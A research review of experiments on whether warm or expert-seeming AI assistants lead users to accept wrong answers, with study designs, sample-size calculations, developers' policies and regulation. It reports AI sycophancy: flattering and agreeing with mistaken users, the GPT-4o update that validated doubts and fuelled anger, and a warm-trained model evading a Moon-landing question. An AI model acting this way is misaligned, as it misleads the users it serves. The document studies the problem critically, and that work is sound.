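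Researchers can reduce these sample sizes without losing precision. One way is to use people's first answers to predict their second ones, instead of subtracting one from the other. Yazan and colleagues' published figures imply that this would lower s from about 24 to 22 points, which cuts the required sample by about a sixth. Asking each participant several questions reduces the sample much more, because chance variation in the answers partly averages out.

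### A design that crosses warmth, expertise and correctness

Researchers could answer the question by turning the warfarin example into an experiment. They would randomly assign each participant to one of four assistants. The assistant would be either plain or friendly, and a line above the chat would describe it as either an AI assistant or an AI assistant that specialises in drug safety.

Each participant would ask the assistant about six combinations of medicines on behalf of an invented patient. Three of the answers would be right and three wrong. The researchers would vary which answers are wrong, so that half of the participants get a right answer to each question and half get a wrong one. Participants would rate how likely the combination is to be safe, from 0 to 100, before and after each answer, and say what they would tell the patient to do.

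Researchers need to estimate the interaction between warmth and expertise separately for right and wrong answers, then compare the two estimates. Testing only wrong answers would be simpler, but it could not distinguish true reinforcement from the careless reading that Ziegler and colleagues' findings suggest. Careless reading pushes the interaction in opposite directions for right and wrong answers, so averaging over both could hide it.

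The study needs fewer participants if everyone gets both kinds of answer. Suppose s is 24 points for a single question, and a participant's changes of mind on different questions have a correlation of 0.2. The researchers would then need the following numbers of participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 3 points.

| What the researchers want to detect | People per version |
|---|---|
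| The interaction, averaged over all six answers | 670 |
| The interaction for wrong answers | 940 |
| A difference between the interactions for wrong and right answers | 1,070 |

About 1,100 people per version, or 4,400 in all, would cover all three. An experiment with one question per person would need almost twice as many for the basic interaction alone. The correlation of 0.2 is a guess, which the researchers should check in a pilot study. If it were 0.5, the interaction for wrong answers would need about 1,340 people per version. The researchers should also draw the six questions at random from a much larger set, since a result based on the same six might not apply to other questions.

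Researchers should take as much care with the wording of the answers as with the sample size. They should write the answers in advance and match the plain and friendly versions for length and readability. Sympathy is a safer cue than praise or emojis. In a pilot study, they should ask participants how friendly, honest and expert each version seems, because people may not notice the cue. In *Trust Me, I'm a Chatbot*, a bachelor's thesis with 108 participants, Oleksa (2026) found that people rated a chatbot instructed to express care no warmer than a neutral one. They also followed its advice only slightly more, a difference that could easily be chance.

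Oleksa's study also shows why the questions should leave room for people's answers to change. In about 11% of cases, the participant's first answer was already so close to the end of the scale that the chatbot could not recommend a more extreme one, and Oleksa had to discard those cases. Asking about combinations of medicines that most people feel unsure about would avoid this problem. It would also reduce the risk of mistaking a ceiling effect for interference between warmth and expertise.

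Adding a group that gives both ratings without seeing any answer would let the researchers measure how much beliefs drift by themselves. This drift cancels out of the interaction, but not out of the total effect of each assistant. Adding a third, moderate level of warmth would test whether the friendly version has gone past the point where warmth helps, but it would require 50% more participants. Since the wrong answers concern real medicines, the researchers should exclude people who take those medicines and correct every mistake before participants leave.

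With 1,100 people per version, the interaction averaged over the six answers would have a margin of error of about 1.6 points. An estimate close to zero would therefore rule out any interaction large enough to reach the 3-point target. If the separate estimates for right and wrong answers were also close to zero, a developer could reasonably treat the effects of warmth and expertise as additive for questions like these.

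## Testing whether warmth makes people accept wrong answers

Experiments on opinions can show that a friendly assistant changed people's minds, but not that it led them to believe something false. To test that, researchers need questions with known answers and an assistant that sometimes gets them wrong. One recent experiment did this by comparing a warm chatbot with a neutral one that gave the same answers. Others varied something close to warmth, such as a conversational style or a habit of agreeing with the user.

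### Six hard questions

For *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan and colleagues asked 199 people six multiple-choice questions on finance, geography, law and biology. Each question appeared with a chatbot's answer. Every participant saw three right answers and three wrong ones, randomly assigned to the questions. Participants could send the chatbot messages, click a button for a web search or use any other source, while a browser extension recorded the pages they opened. They earned a small bonus for accuracy.

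The researchers first produced neutral answers, then had the warm chatbot rewrite them. Each warm answer began with "Amazing question!", used emojis and emotional words, and ended by offering to explore the topic further. Participants rated the warm chatbot 5.66 out of 7 for warmth and the neutral one 4.78, so the neutral version was again fairly warm.

The table shows how the warm style changed participants' choices. The estimates are in log odds, the usual unit for yes-or-no outcomes. Log odds are the logarithm of the odds, which are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't.

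| Outcome | Chatbot's answers | Effect of warmth (log odds) | Odds multiplied by | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with the chatbot | Wrong | +0.72 | 2.1 | .030 |
| Agreeing with the chatbot | Right | +0.66 | 1.9 | .057 |
| Agreeing with the chatbot | All | +0.47 | 1.6 | .077 |
| Choosing the right option | Wrong | −0.29 | 0.7 | .347 |
| Choosing the right option | All | +0.18 | 1.2 | .225 |

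For a roughly average participant, the estimates imply that warmth raised agreement with wrong answers from about 35% to 53%, and agreement with right answers from about 75% to 85%. These figures are imprecise. If the 35% is correct, the 53% could plausibly be anything from 37% to 68%.

People agreed more with the warm chatbot's mistakes, but they were not clearly less likely to choose the right option. Each question had two other wrong options, so some people who accepted the chatbot's mistake might otherwise have chosen one of those. The experiment was also too small to rule out a loss of accuracy. Across all six questions, users of the warm chatbot were slightly more accurate, though this could easily be chance.

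### An interaction that nobody tested

Yazan and colleagues stress that warmth had a significant effect only when the chatbot was wrong. But they analysed wrong and right answers separately and did not test whether the effect of warmth differed between them. The two estimates, 0.72 and 0.66, are almost the same and fall just on either side of the usual threshold for significance.

The standard errors of the two estimates are 0.33 and 0.35. If the estimates were independent, the standard error of their difference would be

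√(0.33² + 0.35²) ≈ 0.48

The standard error of the difference is probably somewhat smaller than 0.48, because the same people saw both kinds of answer, but the observed difference of 0.06 would still be tiny by comparison. With a standard error of 0.48, the true difference would have to be about 1.3 for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it, which is nearly twice the estimated effect of warmth on wrong answers.

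This matters because a style that increases agreement with all answers also helps people accept right ones, while a style that increased agreement only with wrong answers would only do harm. If the shifts above held for an assistant that is right 80% of the time, users would accept 8 more right answers (75% to 85%) and about 4 more wrong ones (35% to 53%) per 100 questions.

The results look more like a general increase in agreement than a particular tendency to accept wrong answers. A general increase can still leave users less able to separate right answers from wrong ones, because a similar change in odds produces a larger change in percentages when the starting point is closer to 50%. In this example, the gap between the two agreement rates is 40 points without the warm chatbot and 32 points with it. Percentages are the better scale for judging harm because they show how many mistakes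 people accept. But the 8-point difference comes from rough estimates and may not be real.

The estimates may also leave out part of warmth's effect. The statistical models controlled for participants' trust in chatbots, reported at the end, and for how hard they thought each question was for the chatbot. If the warm style increased that trust or made the questions seem easier for the chatbot, the estimates would exclude the extra agreement that resulted.

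### Questions that chatbots get wrong

The researchers had planned to use questions from a public collection that earlier chatbots had answered incorrectly, but found that newer models could answer most of them. They kept one and wrote five themselves, choosing topics on which sources conflict. As the wrong answer to each question, they used the most common misleading answer in the search results.

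This makes the mistakes realistic but also unusually tempting. One question was when a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. The official answer was 2009, for France, and the chatbot's wrong answer was 2000, for Estonia. Yazan and colleagues acknowledge that sources disagree and that the right answer depends on the wording. Someone who accepts 2000 makes a much more understandable mistake than a patient who accepts that ibuprofen is safe to take with warfarin.

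Six questions are also too few to show that the result applies to other questions. The analysis allowed for some questions being harder than others, but assumed that warmth had the same effect on all of them. If warmth mattered a lot for two questions and not at all for the other four, a new set of six could give a quite different average effect.

Here too, participants did not answer before seeing the chatbot's choice, so the 53% is not the share of people the chatbot misled. This doesn't bias the comparison between the two styles, because participants were randomly assigned to a chatbot.

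### Most people who checked always checked

People could look up every answer, yet they accepted many wrong ones. Whether they looked depended mostly on the person, not the question. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 opened none. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to open these websites. Warmth had no detectable effect on whether people checked, so it does not seem to have worked by making them check less.

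Opening more ordinary websites was not associated with higher accuracy. One reason may be that the chatbot's mistakes were also common in search results, so a quick search could easily seem to confirm them. Yazan and colleagues suggest that people anchored on the chatbot's answer because they saw it first, and took a single agreeing source as proof.

The researchers recommend checking answers with other AI tools because people who did so were more accurate, but their follow-up analysis makes that advice doubtful. Participants who used other AI tools more than their peers did better overall, but they were no more accurate than usual on the questions where they used those tools more than usual. They may simply have been better at finding answers.

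### False health advice from a conversational assistant

In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent it one of several prepared questions and received false health information. One false claim was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer, according to McVerry (2026) in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*.

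Participants found the false information more credible when it came from a highly conversational assistant than from a less conversational one. Liao and Sundar attribute this to what they call the negative machine heuristic, a belief that machines are mechanical, can't make subjective judgements and can't detect emotions. The conversational style weakened this belief, and people who held it less strongly trusted the assistant more.

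That explanation isn't settled. In an earlier conference summary of an experiment with the same design and number of participants, Liao and Sundar gave a different one, that the conversational style made people feel they were dealing with a social being. Both could be true, since something that seems social also seems less mechanical. But a statistical link between a belief and trust doesn't show that changing the belief would change the trust.

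Being conversational is also different from being warm. Sundar describes a conversational answer as one that seems tailored to the user's particular question. Either quality can occur without the other. A curt pharmacist, for example, can reply to exactly what the patient asked. Warmth might weaken the same belief about machines, because a sympathetic assistant appears to detect emotions. An experiment would have to vary warmth and conversational style separately to find out.

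The experiment used only false answers, so it can't show whether the conversational style made people worse at telling true advice from false. The style might also have made people more likely to believe true advice, as Yazan and colleagues' warm chatbot seems to have done.

Liao and Sundar also varied the help people had with checking the answer. One group saw only a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. Two groups had a button that checked whether evidence supported the answer; one had to click it to continue, and the other could ignore it. A fourth group had no help. The icon did not reduce trust, which fell only among people who clicked the button. Nearly half of those who could ignore the button clicked it.

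People who choose to click the button may already be more doubtful, so the compulsory button is the better test. Even then, checking might make people doubt everything, including good advice. A verification tool should lower belief in false answers without changing belief in true ones, but an experiment with only false answers can measure only the first effect.

The button took the user straight to the evidence for a claim, whereas the web searches in *The Decision to Verify* returned pages that often repeated the chatbot's mistake. A link to the relevant page of an official leaflet would probably help the warfarin patient more than a general reminder to check.

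### A cheerful financial adviser

*Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025) compared two personalities for an AI adviser: one was extroverted, agreeable and open, and the other was conscientious and more anxious. Each of 31 participants used both advisers, playing an investor with particular needs. After discussing four shares with an adviser, participants ranked the shares, and the researchers compared the ranking with an expert's.

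Rankings made with the extroverted adviser matched the expert's less closely than those made with the conscientious adviser (average correlations of 0.12 and 0.26). Participants still said they were more willing to use the extroverted adviser (5.46 against 4.89 out of 7). The paper concludes that people trusted the adviser that gave worse guidance, and later work, including *The Decision to Verify*, repeats this conclusion.

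Both halves of that conclusion are less certain than they seem. The researchers report no significance test for the difference in rankings, but we can make a rough estimate. If people rank four shares at random, the correlation with the expert's ranking has a standard deviation of 1/√3, or about 0.58. With around 30 rankings for each adviser, the difference between the two average correlations has a standard error of about 0.15. The observed difference of 0.14 is smaller than one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

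As for trust, participants did not rate the two advisers' competence differently. They felt significantly more comfortable relying on the extroverted one only when both advisers had correctly understood most of the investor's needs. Across all participants, the difference in comfort was 0.12 points and not significant. The clear result is that people preferred to use the extroverted adviser.

The advice itself also differed. The extroverted adviser focused on each share's good points and left out serious drawbacks, while the conscientious one gave a more balanced view. Some participants also described the extroverted adviser as assertive and the other as less confident. If the extroverted adviser did mislead people, its omissions are a more likely cause than its friendliness. Warmth training has a similar problem, because changing a model's manner can also change its answers.

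### Agreement strengthens what people already believe

A friendly assistant can also reinforce a user's mistake by agreeing with it. The user then holds the same opinion more firmly, and a study that counts only changes of mind will miss this effect.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested this with 2,405 people in three experiments on personal conflicts. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes from an internet forum whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They then read an AI reply that either sided with them or agreed with the forum. Those whose reply sided with them rated themselves as more in the right, by about 2 points on a seven-point scale, and were less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

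This experiment also varied tone, with half of the replies warm and human-like and half neutral and machine-like. Tone had no significant effect on people's judgements, and it did not significantly change the effect of agreement. The published margins of error imply that the experiment could estimate this interaction to within about 0.45 points, so it could have missed a modest effect of tone, but probably not one close to the 2-point effect of agreement.

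Tone did affect trust. Agreement raised participants' belief in the AI's integrity by 0.61 points, apparently when the tone was neutral, and a warm tone reduced this gain by 0.57 points. Sun and Wang found the same pattern when they combined agreement with compliments, though both interactions were only just statistically significant.

In another of the three experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a live model. Those whose model agreed with them ended about 1 point more convinced they were right, trusted the model about 0.4 points more and were more inclined to use it again. These conflicts had no outside verdict, so some of these people may well have been right. The result shows that agreement makes people surer of themselves, but it doesn't show how much of the added certainty was excessive.

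In the remaining experiment, 801 people were told that the reply came from either an AI or a person. They trusted the supposed person more, but the label did not significantly change how much the reply persuaded them. Agreement had a larger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective. This could be because a speaker's image strengthens the message, or because people tend to call a reply objective once it has convinced them.

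All these comparisons are between an agreeing AI and a disapproving one. Some of the 2-point difference must come from supportive replies raising people's opinion of themselves and some from critical replies lowering it, but we don't know how much each contributes. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing an affirming AI with one that presents several perspectives without taking sides. However, Cheng and colleagues found that people often read neutral replies about conflicts as approval, so a neutral comparison may be hard to create.

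### Facts harden opinions and validation makes chats pleasant

Rathje, Ye and colleagues found a similar effect on political opinions in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. In three experiments with 3,285 people, short conversations with agreeable chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and increased their certainty, while chatbots that challenged people had the opposite effects. People regarded the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased.

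In the third experiment described by Hedrih (2026) in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are “better than average”*, some chatbots gave facts on one side of the issue, while others only validated or disagreed with the participant without giving any facts. The one-sided facts mainly explained why participants' views became more extreme and certain, and the validation mainly explained how much they enjoyed the chat. Validation is much closer to warmth than facts are, so this is further evidence that a pleasant manner affects beliefs less than the content that comes with it.

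One-sided facts can mislead people who reason carefully, even if each fact is true. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) explains this mathematically. A user who receives examples chosen to fit their hypothesis, but treats them as a fair sample of the world, becomes more certain without getting closer to the truth.

Suppose the warfarin patient is 60% sure that ibuprofen is safe for them. The assistant mentions three true facts that seem to support this, such as that millions of people take ibuprofen. The patient thinks the assistant is twice as likely to mention each fact if ibuprofen is safe for them as if it isn't. Their odds rise from 1.5 to 1.5 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 12, or about 92%. But an assistant that looks only for supporting facts would have found three either way. Its answer is therefore not evidence, so the patient should still be 60% sure and is overconfident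 by 32 percentage points.

A smaller experiment seems to contradict these results. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 people discuss three policies, including a four-day working week, with one of four versions of the same model. One version put accuracy first, two were sycophantic to different degrees, and the default had no special instructions. People changed their opinion rating in about 37% of discussions, with no significant difference between versions. They trusted the sycophantic versions no more than the default and trusted the accuracy-first version less (3.73 against 4.26 out of 5).

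The difference has two likely explanations. First, the default model already agreed with users' stated views 72% to 80% of the time in separate tests, so making it more sycophantic would have had less effect. Second, a count of changed ratings doesn't distinguish opinions that became firmer from those that became softer. People moved away from the neutral point in 28% of discussions with the default version and 19% with the accuracy-first one. With about 50 people per version, that gap is only suggestive, but it is in the direction Rathje and colleagues would predict.

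Naveed and Fain did not vary tone separately from agreement, so people may have disliked the accuracy-first version because it contradicted them or because its tone was cool. A developer would need to know which, because only the tone is easy to fix.

### Why warmth helped in one experiment and not in others

The experiments that isolate tone most cleanly disagree about its effect.

| Experiment | What users did | Warm style | Effect of warmth |
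|---|---|---|---|
| *The Decision to Verify* | Answered factual questions | Praise and emojis | More agreement |
| Flood barrier | Judged a budget | Praise and emojis | Less persuasion, without tailoring |
| Eder and colleagues | Debated a policy | Outgoing manner | No clear difference |
| Cheng and colleagues | Judged their own conduct | Friendly, human-like tone | No clear difference |

The type of warmth can't be the whole explanation, because the first two experiments came from the same team and used almost the same warm style but had opposite results.

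Yazan and colleagues suggest that warmth matters when people are uncertain. In *The Decision to Verify*, sources often conflicted, and a friendly tone may have led people to favour the chatbot's answer. Participants knew little about the topics, rating their familiarity at about 2 out of 7. But warmth reduced persuasion in the flood-barrier experiment, where participants couldn't have had any prior knowledge because the city was invented. Uncertainty therefore isn't enough for warmth to increase persuasion, though it may be necessary. Neither experiment tested whether warmth had more effect on less certain people.

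The two experiments don't differ in stakes either, because a wrong answer had almost no consequences in either. In Cheng and colleagues' work, agreement swayed people about half as much when they discussed a real conflict as when they imagined one. That could mean people are harder to sway when more is at stake, but those who discussed a real conflict also had a live conversation instead of a single reply. Even Liao and Sundar's participants were trying out a health assistant, not deciding on their own treatment.

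The user's goal is a more promising explanation, though not in the form that Linne and colleagues proposed. Their theory predicts that warmth should matter little to people who want to be accurate, yet people who were paid for accuracy agreed more with the warm chatbot. The effect of warmth may instead depend on whether users want an answer or are defending a position. Participants in *The Decision to Verify* had a question, and the chatbot answered it. In the flood-barrier experiment, the assistant tried to talk people out of trusting experts, and praise from someone arguing with you can look like a sales technique. Participants in Eder and colleagues' experiment also discussed a proposal with a model that had taken a side.

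This explanation fits the table, but it was proposed after the results were known and relies heavily on an effect with a p-value of .030 from six questions. The disagreement could also be due to chance. A fair test would give people the same friendly text either as a reply to a question they had asked or as an argument against a view they had just stated. If the explanation is right, warmth should increase agreement in the first case but not in the second. The warfarin patient, who has asked a question, would then be among the users most likely to accept a wrong answer from a friendly AI.

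## Choosing how warm and how authoritative an assistant should be

Developers have to choose an assistant's manner before researchers know when friendliness makes people believe it. Different experiments on "warmth" have changed an assistant's courtesy, empathy, praise or agreement, and those on "expertise" have changed its tone, credentials or the quality of its answers. The choice is easier to make one trait at a time, because developers can adjust most of these traits separately and the arguments about each are different.

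The next two tables give the basis for each suggested choice. "Evidence" means experiments tested something close to the choice, "inference" means the choice extends their results to a new situation, and "value judgement" means no experiment could settle it.

### Courtesy, empathy, praise and agreement

| Part of warmth | What the warfarin patient might read | Suggested choice | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
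| Courtesy | "Hello, I can help with that." | Keep it | Value judgement |
| Empathy | "That sounds like a miserable headache." | Use it when the user shows distress, and check that the facts stay the same | Inference |
| Praise | "Amazing question!" | Praise only good work, and explain what is good about it | Inference |
| Agreement | "Yes, ibuprofen should be fine." | Agree only when the facts support it | Evidence |

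Courtesy is easy to justify because most people prefer it and it needn't change the advice. It may still add a little unearned credibility. Kadambi and colleagues found that instructing a chatbot to be warm made it seem more competent as well as friendlier, though their instruction asked for much more than good manners. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, sets the default manner as that of a colleague rather than a close friend, which seems about right.

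Empathy may help people take in correct but unwelcome information. The patient with the headache hopes to be told they can take ibuprofen, and a blunt refusal might send them looking for a different answer. In Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), Anthropic's Amanda Askell similarly describes telling hard truths without harshness as a way of caring for someone. There is little direct evidence that empathy helps in this way. The warm style in *The Decision to Verify* may have increased agreement with right answers, but participants had no reason to dislike those answers.

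The main evidence against empathy is the Oxford study, in which warmth training made models less accurate, especially when users were sad. Another concern is that an empathetic assistant may seem to have feelings itself, as Kirk and colleagues' month-long study suggests. OpenAI rejects a reply in which the assistant tells a sad user that it feels down too, and also one that merely says language models have no feelings. It accepts a reply that asks about the user.

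Kindness may also be good in itself. A frightened person is better off with a kind answer than a brusque one, even if both leave them with the same beliefs. Experiments can measure how much a kind manner reduces accuracy, but they can't determine how much of a reduction is acceptable for the sake of kindness.

Praise is useful to someone who wants to know whether their work is good, and it should be as accurate as the rest of the answer. "Amazing question!" at the top of every answer gives the user no information, because it appears whatever they ask. The effects of praise are also hard to predict. Praise and emojis increased agreement in one of Yazan and colleagues' experiments and reduced persuasion in the other. The two cues always appeared together, so nobody knows which was responsible.

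The evidence is clearest on the effect of agreeing with users. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment on imagined disputes, replies that agreed with people made them surer that they were right, while the tone of the reply made no clear difference. But users are often right, and constant correction is tiresome. For example, if someone says Massachusetts is their favourite state, OpenAI doesn't want the assistant to point out that it is technically a commonwealth.

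Under OpenAI's rule for factual questions, the facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question. This is easy to test by asking each question with and without a mistaken opinion attached. The test should also catch evasion. The University of Oxford reports that when researchers asked one warm-trained model whether the Moon landings were real, it replied that there were "lots of differing opinions". Counting only outright agreement would miss that answer, which could leave a user just as misinformed.

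### Confident tone, credentials, citations and stated uncertainty

| Sign of expertise | What the warfarin patient might read | Suggested choice | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident tone | "Don't take ibuprofen with warfarin." | Use it only for answers that are very likely to be right | Inference |
| Credentials | "Drug safety specialist" | Describe the assistant's sources instead | Value judgement |
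| Citations | A link to a drug's official leaflet | Link to the passage that settles the question | Inference |
| Stated uncertainty | "I'm less sure about ibuprofen gel." | Mention it when it should change what the user does | Inference |

A confident tone saves the user time when the answer is right and does the most harm when it is wrong. OpenAI ranks the outcomes from best to worst as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Deciding when to hedge also requires knowing how much worse each outcome is than the one before it.

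Suppose, with invented values, that the five outcomes are worth 10, 7, 0, −10 and −30 points to someone asking about a film. If q is the chance that the answer is right, then

value of a confident answer = 10q − 30(1 − q) = 40q − 30

value of a hedged answer = 7q − 10(1 − q) = 17q − 10

The confident answer is worth more than the hedged one when q is above 87%, and the hedged answer is worth more than no answer when q is above 59%. If mistakes about warfarin are ten times as bad, the last two values become −100 and −300, and the thresholds rise to about 98.5% and 93%. An assistant with a 90% chance of being right should then answer the film question confidently, but tell the patient that it doesn't know the answer and that a pharmacist will know it.

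This requires the assistant to estimate its own reliability well, which developers have to check. It also suggests a problem with OpenAI's default of expressing doubt in ordinary phrases such as "I think" instead of percentages. Those phrases sound natural, but "I think" could mean 60% or 95% confidence, and the patient should act differently in each case.

Putting a warning on every answer doesn't help users tell which answers are reliable, and in Liao and Sundar's experiment a small warning icon did not reduce trust in false health advice. OpenAI's rule of thumb is to mention uncertainty when it would, or should, influence what the user does. There is little uncertainty about the danger of combining ibuprofen with warfarin, and a string of caveats could weaken a warning that the patient needs.

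Credentials are harder to justify. A label such as "drug safety specialist" could tell users something true if the assistant consults a good database, but it also implies training and a licence that no assistant has. Naming the database and the date of its last update gives users the same information without implying those qualifications. Developers may lose little by dropping the label, since Gallegos and colleagues found that calling an AI an expert added almost nothing to the persuasive effect of its written policy messages. Nobody has shown that this holds for medical advice.

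On medical, legal and financial questions, OpenAI wants the assistant to say briefly that it is not a professional or that the user should consult one, which is nearly the opposite of presenting a credential. It also wants the assistant to give real help. For a user who gets dizzy on standing up, OpenAI accepts a reply that explains the common causes and when to see a doctor, and rejects one that only gives a diagnosis.

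Citations let users check an answer, but they may also reassure people who never open them. Many participants in *The Decision to Verify* opened no ordinary websites, so developers should check whether each linked passage supports the sentence it accompanies. A link to a drug's full leaflet looks as authoritative as a link to its section on interactions, but it makes the answer much harder for a patient to check.

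### A plain assistant also influences people

Removing warmth has some support as a precaution, since the Oxford models trained to be cold were mostly about as accurate as the originals or better. But a plain manner doesn't make an assistant less persuasive. In the flood-barrier experiment, the plain assistant was the most persuasive of the four versions.

A neutral tone can also make flattery harder to notice. In Sun and Wang's study, agreement seemed more genuine from a neutral model than from a complimentary one. A developer who makes an assistant less warm should still test how readily it agrees with users.

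An assistant can instead adapt its manner to the request, answering factual questions directly and showing more sympathy to people in distress. Shi and colleagues' models were more honest under pressure when trained this way than when trained to be warm throughout. The difficult cases involve both a factual question and distress, such as a frightened patient asking about a dose. The sentences around the fact can probably change with the patient's mood, as long as the fact, its prominence and any warning stay the same.

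### What OpenAI and Anthropic have done

The best-documented failure of an assistant's personality began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

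OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. It believes this and other changes weakened the main training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have caused the problem. Testing one change at a time can miss such interactions.

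Before the release, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but its scores on the standard tests were generally good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the users' approval and released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call". It promised to let behaviour problems block a release even when user trials go well.

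This is the company's own account, and it gives no figures for how much more often the model agreed with people or how far their beliefs moved. It is good evidence that users can prefer a worse assistant, but it gives little indication of how many users the assistant misled.

OpenAI also argued in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that one default personality could not suit 500 million weekly users. By January 2026, users could choose ChatGPT's basic style and adjust its warmth and use of emojis, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). An argument for offering this choice is that it respects users' preferences, which is a value judgement. The risk is that the people who choose the most warmth may include those most inclined to rely on it, such as lonely users. This is a guess, but developers can check it.

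The default has also kept changing. Between 22 January and 16 March 2026, OpenAI announced four changes to the tone of its Instant models. The changes were meant to make them more conversational, then more measured, then less likely to use caveats and overly declarative phrasing, and finally less likely to tease what they could say next. Removing empty caveats helps, but removing caveats that marked unreliable answers does harm, and users who find caveats annoying can't easily tell which kind is gone.

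OpenAI revised the *Model Spec* again on 18 August 2026. The update clarifies how an assistant should handle a false or unsupported premise and adds a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. Both changes matter here because a false premise invites the assistant to agree, and a false impression of its abilities works like a false credential. The October 2025 version says the assistant must never steer users towards its own agenda, whether through psychological pressure or by leaving out relevant facts. It also bans white lies, but still asks the assistant to be warm, with a frank friendliness that doesn't sound saccharine or like a therapist.

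In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI presents the *Spec* as a target and doesn't claim that its models already meet it. For *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested compliance with 596 prompts, using another model to grade the responses. GPT-4o complied on 72% of them, GPT-5.3 Instant on 84% and GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%. The prompts cover 225 requirements, with fewer than three prompts each on average, so the test can't precisely measure compliance with any single requirement. Guo and Wolfe report results by model and by section of the *Spec* but not by warmth setting, so the scores can't be used to tell whether a user who turns the warmth up gets worse answers.

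System cards, companies' reports on a new model's safety tests, would be a natural place for such results. A card also has to identify the exact version tested, because a test of one version's personality may not apply to another. OpenAI's August card, *GPT-5.6* (2026), distinguishes between July and August versions of GPT-5.6 Sol, which were in use at the same time in different products.

Anthropic relies less on specific rules. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how its Claude models should behave, the company says it generally prefers to cultivate good values and judgement, though it concedes that this makes a model less predictable and harder to evaluate. It still sets a demanding standard for honesty, which includes being calibrated and non-manipulative, as the blogger thezvi notes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*. *Enterprise Sycophancy* (2026) quotes Anthropic's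 wish for Claude to be "diplomatically honest rather than dishonestly diplomatic", and its view that giving deliberately vague answers to placate people violates honesty. The answer about differing opinions on the Moon landings does not meet that standard.

Anthropic has also measured how often Claude is sycophantic. In a 2026 study, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, it used an automatic classifier to check conversations where people had asked for personal guidance. The classifier found sycophancy in 9% of them overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The average across topics can therefore be low even when an assistant is often sycophantic on the subjects where people most want support.

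### Whether tone alone could break the law

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only when the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to one they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

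A friendly tone alone would probably not meet these conditions, because a greeting conceals nothing and most advice from a friendly assistant does no significant harm. A false claim to specialise in drug safety is more likely to meet them, because it is deceptive and bad advice about warfarin can put someone in hospital. A developer might also break the law by releasing a personality that its own tests had shown led patients to accept dangerous answers. These are inferences from the wording of the law, and a court might read it differently.

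China has more specific rules on human-like AI services, which took effect on 15 July 2026, as Science and Technology Daily's *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (2026) reports. According to a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), providers may not cater excessively to users, make them emotionally dependent and damage their real relationships. They also may not use emotional manipulation to induce unreasonable decisions that harm users' legitimate rights and interests.

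Tone matters more directly under these rules, but again it is unlikely to be enough without dependence or a harmful decision. The rules apply only to services that simulate a human personality to provide ongoing emotional interaction, and they exclude work assistants, customer service and services that answer factual questions. So they probably don't cover an assistant that only answers questions about medicines, but they could cover a companion app that gives the same advice about ibuprofen.

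Fines run from 10,000 to 200,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $30,000), which is little to a large company. The authorities can also order a provider to stop offering the service. Providers must submit a safety assessment before launch and again when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. Neither law gives developers a usable limit on warmth, so they have to set their own.

### A release test for a friendlier personality

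Suppose a developer has made a friendlier version of an assistant that answers questions about medicines. To decide whether to release it, the developer can compare it with the current version in three tests and ask users which they prefer.

In the first test, both versions answer 3,000 typical user questions. In the second, both answer 3,000 questions in which the user states a wrong belief. In the third, 1,000 users per version each see three of that version's right answers and three of its wrong ones, and decide what they would do.

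The developer only needs to test the combination of warmth and expertise that users will meet, so it can run these tests without knowing whether the two reinforce each other. If the assistant will describe itself as a specialist to users, it should do so in the test. Each warmth setting offered is in effect another version to test.

Users' decisions can be reduced to a single score, using the accuracy from the first test to give right and wrong answers their proper weight. Per 1,000 questions,

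score = right answers accepted − h × wrong answers accepted

Here h is the number of accepted right answers needed to make up for one accepted wrong answer. The developer sets h at 5 for this product. Choosing h is a value judgement, and pharmacists would be good people to consult. All the numbers below are invented.

| | Current | Friendlier | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 87% | 90% |
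| Agrees with a wrong user belief | 8% | 15% | 8% |
| Users accept right answers | 78% | 86% | 83% |
| Users accept wrong answers | 40% | 54% | 41% |
| Right answers accepted, per 1,000 questions | 702 | 748 | 747 |
| Wrong answers accepted, per 1,000 questions | 40 | 70 | 41 |
| Score (h = 5) | 502 | 397 | 542 |
| Users who prefer it to the current version | – | 62% | 55% |

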